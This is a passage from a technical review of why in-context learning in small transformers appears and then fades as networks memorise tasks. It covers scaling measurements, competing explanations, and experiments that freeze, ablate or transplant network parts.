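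Task diversity has a less simple effect in this theory. When a kernel learner learns a component depends on the component's eigenvalue, not on its size in the target. Increasing the number of tasks $M$ mainly shrinks the memorising components, because chance deviations from a normal distribution fall as $1/\sqrt M$. The learner may therefore begin to memorise at about the same time but need more components before it is close to dMMSE. The time of lowest loss on new tasks and the time when the learner is halfway to dMMSE could then scale quite differently with $M$.

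| Explanation | Halving weight decay | Doubling the number of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Norm pressure | Doubles the time | Adds a constant |
| Kinetic | Doubles the time where decay causes the fading, otherwise no effect | Multiplies the time by 1.6, if the fade follows the memorisation law described below |
| Bayesian | No effect, apart from smaller terms | Multiplies it by 4.6, if the gaps change as in the example |
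| Capacity limit of 7,000 | No direct effect | Multiplies it by 1.4 from 1,000 to 2,000 tasks, and by 16 from 3,000 to 6,000 |
| Underfitting | No effect | Delays it, with no fixed exponent |

### Measurements of the onset and the threshold

The most precise scaling test so far comes from Nguyen and Reddy. They measured $I_K(\infty)$, the time the MLP alone takes to memorise the item-label pairs, and found that it grew as the number of pairs to the power 0.7. A hundredfold increase in pairs therefore made memorisation take only about 25 times as long. They know of no theory that predicts this exponent, but its measured value determines a second exponent.

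ICL forms only if the time it needs, which is proportional to the context length $N$, is shorter than this memorisation time. At the threshold $K^*$ the two are equal, so

$$N \propto (K^*)^{0.7}, \qquad\text{and}\qquad K^* \propto N^{1/0.7} \approx N^{1.43}.$$

To test this, they trained the full transformer at several context lengths and many task diversities. For each length, they fitted an S-shaped curve to the final ICL accuracy and took its midpoint as the threshold. The thresholds grew with context length with an exponent of 1.41. This is strong evidence because the predicted exponent came from MLPs that had no context. If the MLP experiments had given an exponent of 0.65 or 0.75, the predicted exponent would have been 1.54 or 1.33, respectively.

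A separate experiment tested the onset by giving the network a new pool of pairs at every step, so that it had nothing to memorise. Across about a hundred random starts per context length, the median time to reach 95 per cent accuracy grew in proportion to the length, as predicted. A two-layer transformer gave the same linear relation.

The onset scales differently in the Markov task. Gibson and colleagues derive the onset of 2-Gen from weak correlations that gradually train the second attention layer to attend to earlier occurrences of the current state. Position $i$ contributes about $1/i$, so the contributions sum to roughly $\log N$. The onset time should therefore grow as $N/\log N$ if the network trains only on the last prediction in each sequence, and as $N/(\log N)^2$ if it trains on every prediction.

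Small transformers trained with plain gradient descent followed both patterns. When the researchers used AdamW (a version of Adam with separate weight decay) and trained on every prediction, the onset time hardly changed with sequence length, because Adam's rescaling of the gradients cancels the factor that contains $N$. The prediction also failed with rotary position encoding, a common way of encoding the distance between two items for attention heads. The researchers' main networks used both. The exponent therefore depends on the whole training set-up, so a mismatch doesn't by itself refute the proposed circuit.

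Neither set of results measures the fade. The memorisation law comes from an MLP that learns alone. After ICL has formed, memorisation continues with most of its error signal removed, so the exponent of 0.7 may not hold. It would hold if ICL slowed the learning of every pair by the same factor, but the slowdown could differ between common and rare pairs, or between easy and hard ones.

### Measurements of the fade

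The times that Carroll and colleagues report for the fade in regression don't follow a single power law. The exponent is about 0.24 between 16 and 46 tasks and about 0.85 between 64 and 256. The times also jump between 46 and 64 tasks, which raises the exponent for the full range to 0.88.

The exponent also depends on whether time is measured in steps or in total learning rate applied. The learning rate rose linearly from zero during the first 50,000 steps, and every switch in the table happened in that period, so the total applied by step $t$ was proportional to $t^2$. Using this total instead of the step count raises the exponent between 64 and 256 tasks from 0.85 to 1.7. The larger exponent is more appropriate if progress depends on the amount of movement through weight space, and the smaller one if it depends on the amount of data. All the runs shared one random start, so the variation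 in either exponent between starts is unknown.

In the Markov task, Gibson and colleagues found that the interval between the onset of 2-Gen and memorisation grew roughly as $(7000 - K)^{-2}$, where $K$ is the number of chains. A capacity limit predicts this pattern, and no power law in $K$ with a constant exponent would fit it near the limit. The estimate comes from fitting a curve with a linear offset to the median of four random starts at each value of $K$.

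That curve alone would be weak support for a limit, because a divergence is hard to detect far from the limit. Between 500 and 2,000 chains, $(7000-K)^{-2}$ grows by a factor of 1.69, and so does a power law in $K$ with an exponent of 0.38. At 1,000 chains the two curves differ by only about 11 per cent. They separate clearly only close to the limit, where the runs take longest.

The second estimate of the limit, near 5,000 chains, is useful because it doesn't depend on the shape of the divergence. Gibson and colleagues counted a chain as memorised if the network's loss on it was at least 0.001 lower than that of 2-Gen. Networks that trained on fresh chains throughout, and so had nothing to memorise, showed chance differences of about this size. The fraction of memorised chains followed an S-shaped curve during training, and the researchers drew their straight line through the levels where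 the fitted curves flattened out. Both the levels and the line are extrapolations, but they could easily have given a limit of 50,000 chains, or no limit.

Nguyen and Reddy report that the transient solution fades earlier under stronger weight decay, but they do not give an exponent, so the $1/\lambda$ prediction remains untested in their network.

### Memorisation times in diffusion models

The clearest scaling law for a late memorising solution comes from diffusion models, which generate images by starting from random noise and removing it in small steps. A diffusion model that perfectly fits its training objective on a finite set of images can only reproduce those images, so, as with dMMSE, good training performance and useful behaviour eventually conflict. In *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025) trained such models on sets of between 128 and 32,768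 small greyscale photographs of faces.

Image quality peaked after about 100,000 steps, regardless of the number of training images, and copying began later. The researchers generated 10,000 images at each checkpoint and classed an image as a copy if its nearest training image was less than a third as far away as the second nearest. They then scaled the curves for the fraction of copies to the same final height and divided training time by the number of training images. The resulting curves coincided and rose at about 300 steps per image. Memorisation time was therefore proportional to dataset size, which is a scaling exponent of 1. With more than about 330 images, the model produces good new images for a period before it starts copying, and this period lengthens as the dataset grows.

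They also compared two criteria for timing the switch, which few studies of transformers have done. The gap between training and test loss opened before the first copies appeared, but both times grew in proportion to the number of images, so the choice of criterion here changed the constant of proportionality but not the exponent.

Bonnaire and colleagues ruled out the explanation that larger datasets delay memorisation because the model trains on each image less often. They used every training image in every update, so all models had trained on each image equally often at a given step. Models with more images still memorised later, in the same proportion. The same control could show how much of the exponent of 0.7 in the MLP experiments comes from the frequency of each pair.

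Their explanation resembles the underfitting one. The function that reproduces the training images is very irregular when little noise is left, and networks learn smooth functions first. In a simplified model with fixed random features, the time to learn each part of the function is the inverse of an eigenvalue, as in kernel regression. Doubling the width of the full networks halved both the time they took to generate good images and the time they took to start copying training images, which is a kinetic effect.

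They conclude that copying never occurs above some dataset size, which depends on the model. Gibson and colleagues note the parallel with their own result, in which learning speed sets one boundary and capacity another. But the longest run can't by itself establish that copying never occurs, because the linear law predicts that with 32,768 images copying would start at about 9.8 million steps, and training stopped soon after, at 11 million.

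The analogy with ICL is limited because a diffusion model memorises individual training examples, while the transformers memorise tasks and apply them to new inputs. The result shows that memorisation time can follow a clean power law in a large, realistic network, but it doesn't give the exponent for a switch from ridge to dMMSE.

### How fits go wrong

Many formulas look like power laws over a short range. Between sequence lengths of 256 and 1,024, $N/\log N$ grows roughly like $N^{0.84}$ and $N/(\log N)^2$ roughly like $N^{0.68}$. Distinguishing either from a true power law takes a much wider range, and transient solutions often don't appear over one. In the regression runs, ridge was fully transient only from 16 to 128 tasks, a factor of eight.

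Ignoring the time the network takes to form the early solution can bias the estimated scaling exponent. Suppose the network needs 2,000 steps to form the early solution and then 10 more steps per task to abandon it. The switch comes at step 2,640 with 64 tasks and at step 12,240 with 1,024. A power law without an offset gives an exponent of 0.55, although the delay after the early solution forms is exactly proportional to the number of tasks. Adding a free offset to the formula removes this bias, but with only five or six points, a wide range of exponents can fit the data. Measuring when the early solution forms in each run and subtracting that time, as Gibson and colleagues did, is better than fitting the offset.

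Leaving out runs that end before the switch biases the fitted exponent downwards. Suppose the typical switch time rises from 100,000 to 400,000 steps when the number of tasks quadruples, so the exponent is 1, and all runs stop at 400,000 steps. Half of the runs with more tasks will then show no switch. If the logarithm of the switch time has a standard deviation of 0.5, the other half will have a median switch time of about 286,000 steps, and the exponent will appear to be 0.76. Researchers can correct this bias by keeping the unfinished runs in the fit as lower bounds on the switch time, a standard method in medical studies where some patients outlive the trial. Nguyen and Reddy's weight-decay experiment includes unfinished runs, so any exponent fitted to its results would need this correction.

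Random initialisation can make times vary widely between runs. In the minimal model, the time for ICL to form is proportional to $e^{-\beta_0}$, so normally distributed values of the initial matching strength $\beta_0$ produce a long tail of slow runs, which Nguyen and Reddy also saw in the full transformer. If $\beta_0$ has a standard deviation of 0.5, one run in 40 takes more than 2.7 times as long as the median. The median of four runs is then typically off by about 30 per cent, and an exponent estimated from two such medians, measured at settings a factor of four apart, has an error of nearly 0.3. An error that large is enough to confuse the memorisation law's exponent of 0.7 with simple proportionality. Fade times may vary less than onset times, but an experimenter has to measure their spread before trusting an exponent.

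### Scalings still to measure

None of these papers reports how the fade time in a transformer depends on context length. The rough count for kernel regression implies that doubling the context delays the degree-five component sixteenfold but the degree-three component only fourfold, so the generalising period should lengthen quickly as context grows. Training transformers at several context lengths with task diversity fixed would test this. The training sequences would need to be long enough to keep dMMSE and ridge distinct.

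The papers also don't report how the fade changes when the loss gap changes and the complexity gap stays the same. The Bayesian explanation's most exact prediction is for this case, where the time of the fade should slightly more than double each time the loss gap halves. The papers don't measure the fade against model width at a constant learning speed either, or date any switch by the 50 per cent point of the Flip test. Turnbull and Simon varied the fourth-order statistics of their tasks in three steps, which is enough to establish an order but not a curve.

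The exponent for weight decay would be the easiest to measure, because the one-layer network of Nguyen and Reddy is small and already shows the fade. Repeating their sweep with two or three speeds of memorisation would also show how the fade time depends on $\varepsilon$. If the fade time is proportional to $1/(\varepsilon\lambda)$, weight decay is removing a solution that memorisation has made unnecessary. If it depends only on $\lambda$, weight decay can remove the solution without memorisation happening first.

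## Changing the learning speed or the final advantage of one strategy

The most direct test of the kinetic explanation is to change only how fast a network learns one strategy. If the architecture and data stay the same, the network can still reach the same solutions, so a capacity limit predicts no effect. The Bayesian explanation also predicts no effect, because an ideal learner compares only the loss and complexity of the finished solutions. A complementary test removes the small loss advantage that the late strategy has at the end of training. Researchers have tried both tests, although some of their changes had unintended effects.

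### Slowing the generalising circuit

In the Markov task, the 2-Gen strategy counts transitions, which requires the first attention layer to attend to the previous state. Gibson and colleagues slowed the learning of this attention pattern. Near the lower diversity threshold, 2-Gen competes with 1-Mem, which identifies a training chain from how often each state occurs, regardless of order. The change should therefore hold back 2-Gen but not 1-Mem.

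Their method, gradient reweighting, splits each position's attention to the previous state, $A'$, into two parts:

$$A = \rho A' + (1-\rho)\,\mathrm{stop}(A').$$

The function "stop" passes its value forward but counts as a constant in gradient calculations. The two parts add up to $A'$, so the network's predictions don't change, but the gradient on this attention weight is multiplied by $\rho$. Gibson and colleagues set $\rho$ to 0.1 and trained for ten times as many steps to allow for the slower learning.

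The threshold for generalising roughly doubled from its normal value of about 94 chains. The longer training can't explain this, because extra steps give 2-Gen more time to form and could only lower the threshold. Over some range of task diversity, the same architecture trained on the same data generalised at the normal learning speed but never at the reduced one. This is strong evidence that learning speed sets the lower threshold.

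The size of the shift is harder to interpret. The circuit also needs its second attention layer to match the current state with earlier occurrences, and the two components help each other to grow. Let $\delta$ be the strength of previous-state attention and $\beta$ the strength of matching. Without a smaller term that affects only $\delta$, Gibson and colleagues' equations for the start of training reduce to

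$$\frac{d\beta}{dt} = a(1+\delta), \qquad \frac{d\delta}{dt} = \rho\, a\, \beta,$$

where $a$ is a constant that depends on the task. Starting from zero, the solution is $\delta = \cosh(\sqrt{\rho}\,a t) - 1$, so the time to reach any given strength is proportional to $1/\sqrt\rho$. Making one component learn ten times more slowly delays the circuit only about threefold.

Even that figure assumes plain gradient descent. The standard networks in this work used AdamW, which rescales gradients and so would cancel part of the reduction. Gibson and colleagues predicted the direction of the shift but not its size. A quantitative test would measure the delay in 2-Gen separately, measure how memorising time grows with the number of chains, and calculate the new threshold from these two measurements.

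They checked that the change was specific. It delayed 2-Gen when there were many chains, and the network learned 1-Mem at its usual speed when there were few. These checks used plain gradient descent, and the threshold estimates come from four random starts.

### Speeding up memorisation

In a second experiment, Gibson and colleagues made memorising easier. They gave each training chain its own learnable vector and added it to the input of the second MLP whenever a sequence came from that chain, so the network no longer had to infer which chain had produced the sequence. The threshold rose about tenfold. 1-Mem formed sooner than usual when there were few chains, and 2-Gen formed at its normal time when there were many.

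The kinetic explanation predicts this, but so do its rivals, because the injected identity also changes what the network can represent. An ordinary memorising network has to infer the chain from the context and often can't identify it reliably near the start of a sequence. A network that receives the identity can use the right transition probabilities from the first state, so its best possible loss is lower than that of 2-Mem. It also needs no circuit for recognising chains, which makes the memorising solution simpler. A Bayesian learner would favour memorising more strongly for both reasons.

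The vectors also add storage. Each has 64 components, and a ten-state transition matrix has 90 free parameters, so a vector can hold much of the information the network needs about its chain. At 940 chains, the vectors add about 60,000 trainable parameters to a network that otherwise has about 90,000. The threshold should therefore also rise if limited capacity is what causes it.

Giving each sequence a random identity, unrelated to its chain, would control for the extra weights. To separate speed from the lower final loss, an experimenter could train the network to identify the chain through an additional output, without feeding that output back in. This should speed up recognition without lowering the best achievable loss on the main task.

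Both published changes raised the threshold, as would a change that simply damaged 2-Gen. The specificity checks make damage unlikely, but slowing the memorising circuit would be a better safeguard, because the kinetic explanation predicts that this would lower the threshold.

### Why runs split into two groups

Near the threshold, networks that differ only in their random start either generalise early or have not done so by the end of training. Gibson and colleagues saw this split in 64 networks at 94 chains, and Nguyen and Reddy saw it in about 250 networks at 9,666 item-label pairs.

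Nguyen and Reddy's theory explains why late successes are rare. ICL forms once the MLP's accumulated error reaches a required amount $R$, which depends on the starting weights. Suppose this error decays exponentially as the MLP memorises, so that the accumulated amount is $T(1-e^{-t/T})$ and never exceeds $T$. ICL then forms at

$$t = -T\log\!\left(1-\frac{R}{T}\right).$$

| Required amount $R$ | Time at which ICL forms |
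|---|---|
| $0.5\,T$ | $0.7\,T$ |
| $0.9\,T$ | $2.3\,T$ |
| $0.99\,T$ | $4.6\,T$ |
| $T$ or more | Never |

Only runs with $R$ just below $T$ acquire ICL late. If $R$ has median $T$ and its logarithm has a standard deviation of 0.5, half the runs never acquire ICL, 42 per cent acquire it before $2.3\,T$, and 8 per cent acquire it later.

The pattern in this model would be different if a capacity limit kept the MLP's average error from ever falling below 0.5 per cent. The accumulated error would keep rising slowly, and a run with $R = 1.2\,T$ would acquire ICL at about $20\,T$. The slow runs would form a long tail of late successes. Seeing that tail requires long training, because a run stopped at $10\,T$ would look like a permanent failure.

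The split is weaker evidence than the change in gradients, because any training problem with two stable outcomes could produce two groups of runs, whatever determines which outcome a run reaches. The split does show that the outcome depends on the starting weights as well as on the data and architecture, which a purely Bayesian account doesn't predict.

### Removing the bias that starts in-context learning

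Nguyen and Reddy also slowed ICL by balancing the labels in each context. In an ordinary context of 100 labels, always guessing the more common label is right about 54 per cent of the time, which gives the attention head an early training signal for reading labels from the context.

With exactly 50 labels of each kind, this weak signal disappears. In the minimal model, with $w$ for the strength of copying and $\beta$ for the sharpness of matching, the equations for the start of training become

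$$\frac{dw}{dt} = \frac{c_1}{N}\left(e^\beta - 1\right), \qquad \frac{d\beta}{dt} = \frac{c_1}{N}\,w\,e^\beta .$$

With ordinary contexts, $w$ grows even if $w$ and $\beta$ both start at zero. With balanced contexts, neither changes at that point, which is a saddle that training can leave in one of two directions. Near the saddle, the sum $w+\beta$ grows exponentially in magnitude and keeps its sign. Training then leads to ICL if the sum is positive and elsewhere if it is negative.

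Even a run that starts on the right side learns ICL slowly. With a context of 100 items and an MLP at chance, a sum that starts at 0.01 takes about 920 units of time to reach 1, while ICL takes about 250 in total with ordinary contexts. The MLP therefore has much more time to memorise before ICL emerges.

On the wrong side, both $w$ and $\beta$ become negative. The head then attends to the other 99 items instead of the matching one, and its output is reversed. This gives the right answer in balanced contexts, because the opposite label has one more item than the correct label among those 99. But the difference is so small that $w$ must reach about −99 to produce a logit of 1.

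The full transformer behaved much as predicted. Nguyen and Reddy trained at least 20 networks for each number of item-label pairs and counted a run as successful if its final ICL accuracy was above 75 per cent. Far fewer runs succeeded than with ordinary contexts, the threshold rose greatly, and some networks levelled off at poor solutions. Copying the matching label and recalling it from memory both still solve every training example, so an account that compares only fully learned strategies does not obviously explain these results.

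Gibson and colleagues removed a similar bias in the Markov task. On average over their random chains, the next state is slightly more likely to be the one just before the current state, which pushes the first attention layer towards the previous position early in training. To remove this correlation, they replaced the second-to-last state of each sequence with a random draw. In their simplified transformer, previous-state attention then grew quadratically with time instead of linearly, as their theory predicts. Those networks trained on unlimited chains, so they had nothing to memorise. Repeating the change with a fixed set of chains would show whether it also raises the threshold.

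### Giving both strategies the same final loss

In the Omniglot task, ICL has to match two different drawings of a character, while CIWL compares the query with what the network has learned from all 20 drawings of the class. This gives CIWL a small but lasting advantage. For example, if ICL has to guess at random between two labels in one match out of a hundred, its average loss can't fall below about 0.007.

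In 2025, Singh and colleagues removed this difficulty by making the relevant context drawing identical to the query. They kept all 20 drawings per class and the fixed labels, so CIWL was as hard to learn as before. ICL emerged and persisted, and accuracy approached 1 on the Flip test, where ICL and CIWL give different answers. In ordinary training, this accuracy falls to 0.

They repeated the experiment with the 12-layer networks of the 2023 work, making all three context drawings of the query's character identical to the query. ICL again showed no sign of fading. This comparison is less decisive because ICL had only partly faded by the end of training in the ordinary run.

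The researchers chose this experiment because of their toy model. With $E_{\text{ICL}}$ and $E_{\text{CIWL}}$ for the remaining errors of the two strategies, and $\mathbf a$ and $\mathbf d$ for the parts that only one of them uses, its loss is

$$L = \big(E_{\text{ICL}} + \mu\big)\,E_{\text{CIWL}} + \alpha\,\lVert\mathbf a\rVert^2\lVert\mathbf d\rVert^2 .$$

The constant $\mu$ is the final loss disadvantage of ICL, and $\alpha$ is the strength of competition. Once the network has learned ICL completely, $E_{\text{ICL}}$ is zero and the first term shrinks to $\mu E_{\text{CIWL}}$. A positive $\mu$ leaves a weak gradient that slowly builds CIWL, and the competition term then removes ICL. When Singh and colleagues set $\mu$ to zero in simulations, the network learned the faster strategy and kept it. The formula also implies that ICL survives without competition, because the growth of CIWL does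 not weaken ICL when $\alpha = 0$.

### Which explanations need a loss gap

| Explanation | Must the late strategy have a lower final loss? |
|---|---|
| Norm pressure | No, smaller weights are enough |
| Capacity competition | Usually, because competition alone favours neither strategy |
| Kinetic | Not if weight decay weakens the early circuit, otherwise yes |
| Bayesian | Yes, if the late strategy is more complex |
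| Underfitting | Yes, because the network learns the late components only to lower its loss |

The result with matched drawings therefore supports several explanations. It is mainly evidence against the idea that CIWL wins in this network for a reason unrelated to loss, such as smaller weights. But identical drawings might also let ICL work with smaller weights, in which case norm pressure could still explain the result. Only measuring the weights could settle this.

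ICL can fade without a loss gap in some networks, though. In Nguyen and Reddy's task, the context always contains an exact copy of the query, yet ICL still fades if weight decay is stronger on the attention head than on the MLP.

Park and colleagues attribute the fade in the Markov task to the memorising predictor's lower training loss. This difference in loss weakly but persistently favours the memorising solution, which the network learns slowly. They found individual neurons that encode particular state transitions after the switch to 2-Mem but not during the earlier 2-Gen phase.

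Bryan Chan and colleagues also ran experiments in which the two strategies had equal final performance. In some, ICL persisted, and in others the two strategies coexisted. The researchers suggest that the outcome may then depend on how well each strategy performs partway through training, which the final losses don't measure.

### Faster or better?

Making the drawings identical probably both improves ICL and speeds it up, since an exact match is easier to learn. ICL would then remove more of the loss early, leaving less for CIWL to learn from. If ICL persists, CIWL could have lost its advantage, or it could be growing too slowly to see.

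Another experiment by Singh and colleagues suggests a way to separate these possibilities. They first trained a network on data that only CIWL can solve, then switched it to the ordinary data at different points. ICL still appeared and faded when the switch came early, but never appeared when it came late. A long enough head start for CIWL therefore prevented ICL from appearing, although CIWL was also the better strategy in the end on ordinary data.

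Repeating this with identical drawings would be more informative. If ICL has become the better strategy, it should eventually replace a fully formed CIWL. If the two are equally good and ICL normally prevails only because it is learned faster, CIWL should persist.

Another useful experiment would remove CIWL's advantage without affecting ICL. The experimenter could keep the drawings different but swap the two classes' labels in 0.2 per cent of training sequences, both in the context and in the correct answer. Copying from the context would still work, but stored labels would be wrong on those sequences. A network that relied only on stored labels would have a loss of at least 0.014, twice the 0.007 in the example above. ICL should then persist, even though it is no easier to learn than before.

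A network that can find an identical image may not recognise another drawing of the same character. Testing the persistent networks with different drawings would show whether they had kept this broader ability.

### Changing the speed after the transient solution has formed

The speed experiments provide only limited evidence about transience. Gradient reweighting, task identity and balanced labels all changed whether the generalising solution appeared, but nobody used them to change how long it lasted. Gibson and colleagues did measure how long 2-Gen lasted before it was replaced, but they varied only the number of chains.

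To test the fade, an experimenter would train a network on, say, 500 chains until 2-Gen had formed, then make several copies of the network and continue training each with a different learning speed for the memorising circuit. Because the copies all come from the same checkpoint, differences between random starts can't affect the comparison.

Previous-state attention would be a poor target, because 2-Gen and 2-Mem both rely on it. The second MLP, the decoder of the memorising circuit, is a better target, because 2-Gen appears to depend on it much less. With AdamW, the experimenter should scale the final weight updates rather than the gradients, because the optimiser would undo much of a change to the gradients. Weight decay should stay the same in every copy. In the original networks, it was weak enough that an unused weight would take about 690,000 steps to halve.

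If the kinetic explanation of the fade is right, slowing the second MLP's learning tenfold should delay the switch substantially, by up to a factor of ten if that MLP's learning speed is the limiting factor. Speeding it up should make the switch earlier. An ideal Bayesian learner would switch after the same number of examples in every copy. Capacity competition also predicts a delay when memorising slows, so a further set of copies should slow only the matching component of 2-Gen. In the simplest kinetic model, this has little effect on the switch because the early circuit only follows the remaining loss. If the late circuit can develop only as the early one frees shared capacity, the switch should come later.

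No published study appears to have run this experiment. The closest result is from Turnbull and Simon, who delayed memorisation in regression by changing the statistics of a fixed number of tasks. Their transformers had already approached the generalising solution, so the change affected the fading of that solution, but it altered both the memorising solution and the speed of learning it.

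## Freezing, ablating and transplanting parts of the network

Researchers have used freezing, which sets a component's learning rate to zero, and other interventions on single parts of a network to find out whether the early and late solutions share any parts. In the simplest form of the kinetic explanation, each solution has its own subcircuit, whereas capacity competition requires the two to interfere with each other somewhere in the network.

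| Intervention | What the experimenter does | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation | Replaces a part's output with zero or an average in a trained network | Whether the network relies on that part now |
| Activation patching | Copies a vector computed on one input into the network's run on another input | What information the vector carries |
| Weight transplant | Moves a part's weights from one checkpoint into another | Which part's changes altered the behaviour |
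| Freezing | Keeps a part's weights fixed while the rest of the network trains | Whether the switch needs that part to change |

Of these, only freezing changes the course of training.

### The induction circuit

In-context learning (ICL) in small transformers usually depends on an induction circuit, which requires two attention layers. Suppose the input is the image X, its label 24, the image Y, its label 25, and then X again as the query. In the first layer, a previous-token head at each label attends to the image just before it and copies that image into the label's residual stream, so the stream at label 24 also contains X. In the second layer, an induction head at the query attends to label 24 because its stream contains X, and copies that label to the output.

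Neither head is much use alone, which may be why the circuit often forms suddenly. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes an experiment by Catherine Olsson and colleagues, who found that induction heads appeared in language models in a narrow window, roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens into training. They then changed the architecture so that every key already contained information from the previous token. One-layer models, which otherwise never develop this kind of ICL, acquired it, and deeper models acquired it earlier. This is causal evidence that the lack of a previous-token step had been limiting ICL.

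### How CIWL uses the same heads

In 2025, Singh and colleagues traced context-constrained in-weights learning (CIWL) in their two-layer Omniglot network, which has eight heads per layer. At the end of training, the second-layer heads attend from the query X to the label 24 wherever it appears in the context, and copy it to the output. To check that the heads copy labels, the researchers switched on one head at a time and set its attention to the two labels by hand. The output followed the attention almost perfectly.

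A one-layer network trained on the same data learned CIWL just as well, though it never learned ICL. Yet performance dropped sharply when they removed the first layer's entire output from the two-layer network. To see what the second layer uses from the first, they then removed the first layer's contribution to one part of the second layer's computation at a time. Accuracy is measured on the CIWL test, where guessing between the two labels gives 50 per cent.

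| First-layer output removed from | CIWL accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 98.7% |
| The direct path to the network's output | 98.5% |
| Second-layer queries | 95.4% |
| Second-layer values | 59.3% |
| Second-layer keys | 57.5% |

The second layer thus depends heavily on the first for its keys and values, as it does in an induction circuit. However, first-layer heads at a label's position attend to the preceding image during ICL and to the label itself during CIWL. Singh and colleagues believe that during CIWL these heads turn the label into a typical image of its class, so the stream at 24 contains a stored version of X that the second layer can match with the query as before. They found this hard to verify directly.

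If they are right, a simple formula describes the switch. Let $s$ be the share of first-layer attention that goes to the preceding image $\mathbf x_{\text{prev}}$, with the rest going to the label, whose stored class image is $\mathbf m$. For a query $\mathbf x$, the second layer scores the label as

$$\beta\,\big[\,s\,\mathbf x_{\text{prev}}^\top\mathbf x + (1-s)\,\mathbf m^\top\mathbf x\,\big],$$

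where $\beta$ is the sharpness of matching. Suppose that images of the same character have a product of 1 and all others 0. On the Flip test, the label beside X scores $\beta s$ and the label that X had in training scores $\beta(1-s)$, so the crossover comes at $s = 0.5$. On the ICL test, the right label leads by $\beta s$. With $\beta = 10$, that lead falls from 9 to 1 as $s$ falls from 0.9 to 0.1, and the right label's share of the attention drops to 73 per cent. This would explain why ICL also declines on its own test, where CIWL offers no rival answer.

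### Transplants between checkpoints

To find out which layer was responsible for the switch, Singh and colleagues took the second layer and output weights from the end of training and put them into every earlier checkpoint. After the initial flat period, the hybrid networks behaved almost exactly like the originals. ICL rose and faded at about the same points in training, even though the second layer came from a network that no longer used it.

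They also did the reverse, putting the embedding and first layer from one checkpoint into all the later ones. Behaviour then stayed as it had been at that checkpoint. With the first layer from the checkpoint where ICL peaked, even the second layer from the end of training produced ICL.

A successful transplant is stronger evidence than a failed one, because a transplant can fail even when neither layer has changed its function. This would happen if the two checkpoints did the same computation but encoded the information passed between layers differently. The successful transplants show that the second layer's role stayed much the same and that changes in the first layer account for the switch, but not that the switch had to happen there. Since a one-layer network can learn CIWL, a network with a frozen first layer might develop CIWL in its second layer instead.

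### How CIWL helps ICL to form

If both strategies use the same second layer, learning one could help the network learn the other. Singh and colleagues tested this by reassigning the labels in every sequence, so that only ICL would work. The network got stuck for a long time guessing between the two labels in the context, even though ICL had no competing strategy. On the ordinary data, where CIWL also works, ICL had appeared quickly.

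They then repeated the ICL-only training with the second layer and output weights fixed at their values from the end of the ordinary run. ICL now formed quickly, but the second layer had taken part in ICL earlier in that run, so its usefulness might have been left over from then.

A stricter version of the experiment used the second layer from a network trained only on CIWL data. ICL formed when this layer came from checkpoints between about 9.8 and 31.5 million sequences, but not when it came from earlier or later ones. Learning CIWL therefore produces a second layer that supports ICL, but only temporarily. The late failures also show that CIWL can work with a second layer that doesn't support ICL. In the ordinary network, the second layer probably continued to support ICL because ICL had shaped it.

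ICL doesn't seem to be necessary for CIWL to form. When Singh and colleagues prevented first-layer heads from attending to the previous token throughout training, ICL never formed, yet CIWL developed along nearly its usual course. This result is awkward for explanations of the fade in which ICL takes up capacity that CIWL needs, or removes the errors that CIWL learns from, because blocking ICL should then let CIWL develop sooner. It may not have done so because the network also lost whatever help ICL gave in building the second layer, and the two effects cancelled out.

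### The coopetition model

Singh and colleagues call this mixture of cooperation and competition "coopetition". Their toy model represents it with four vectors. The vectors $\mathbf b$ and $\mathbf c$ stand for the shared second-layer parts, $\mathbf a$ for the first-layer part that only ICL uses, and $\mathbf d$ for the one that only CIWL uses. Gradient descent minimises the loss given earlier, where $\mu$ is the final disadvantage of ICL and $\alpha$ the strength of competition. With stars for the target values, and apart from a rescaling for the number of terms, the error of ICL in that loss is

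$$E_{\text{ICL}} = \sum_{i,j,k}\big(a_i^*\,b_j^*\,c_k^* - a_i\,b_j\,c_k\big)^2 .$$

The error of CIWL has the same form, with $\mathbf d$ in place of $\mathbf a$. A strategy therefore works only when all three of its parts are right. CIWL is learned more slowly because $\mathbf d$ has 160 components, while the other vectors have 20 each.

A version with single numbers shows where the cooperation comes from. If the error of ICL is $(1-abc)^2$, where $a$ is the first-layer part and $b$ and $c$ are the second-layer parts, gradient descent changes $a$ at the rate $2bc\,(1-abc)$. With $a$ near zero, that rate is about 0.02 when $b$ and $c$ are both 0.1 and about 2 when they are both 1, so a finished second layer makes the first-layer part grow a hundred times faster.

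With $\mu$ and $\alpha$ both at 0.1, ICL formed quickly in the simulations and then faded as $\mathbf d$ slowly developed. The CIWL error also rose briefly while ICL was forming, although nobody had built this into the model. The researchers checked the transformer's loss on the CIWL test and found a similar bump. In some of the twelve simulations for these settings, the vectors never left the initial plateau.

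The model fits the blocked run less well. In the model, the gradient on $\mathbf d$ scales with the ICL error plus $\mu$. This sum is 0.1 once ICL is perfect and about 1.1 if ICL never forms, so blocking ICL should make the gradient about eleven times as large. The transformer showed no corresponding speedup. Adam may be responsible, because it largely cancels constant rescaling of the gradient. Running the blocked experiment with plain gradient descent would test this.

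The competition term is also an assumption. The researchers added it because the first-layer heads change from one role to the other, and they didn't measure its strength in the transformer.

### Separate circuits in other tasks

Nguyen and Reddy assume almost the opposite arrangement, in which an attention head performs ICL, a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) memorises, and their outputs are added together. They stress that this minimal model describes how the transformer behaves and is not derived from its architecture. In the actual transformer, the attention head's output passes through the MLP, so the two strategies share at least that path. The match between the two test losses during fading, described earlier, is good evidence that the strategies still behave as if they were separate.

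For the Markov task, Gibson and colleagues looked for the circuits directly. They divided their transformer into 23 connections between components and recorded what each one carried on 512 sequences. They replaced what one connection carried with its average over the batch, one connection at a time, and measured how much the predictions changed. The connections with large effects formed a draft circuit, which they tested by ablating all the others at once and by adding or removing single connections.

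In both the 2-Gen and 2-Mem circuits, the first attention layer attends to the previous state and is followed by the first MLP. The circuits differ in the second attention layer, which acts as an induction head for 2-Gen and averages over the sequence to form the task vector for 2-Mem.

Activation patching confirmed that the task vector specifies which chain the network uses for its prediction. Gibson and colleagues took the task vector from a sequence generated by chain A and put it into the network's run on a sequence from chain B. If the chain B sequence ended in state 7, for example, the network predicted what chain A would do after state 7. The current state therefore reaches the second MLP by another route. The same test worked for 1-Mem, with the vector taken from the first attention layer.

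They also trained linear decoders on the task vector. When there were few enough chains, the decoders could identify the chain better than they could recover the sequence's transition statistics. So the memorising circuit doesn't just store the same counts as 2-Gen in another form.

Removing a circuit doesn't necessarily remove the behaviour it normally produces. In the run described earlier, where the second attention layer could only average, a wide enough network still generalised without an induction head.

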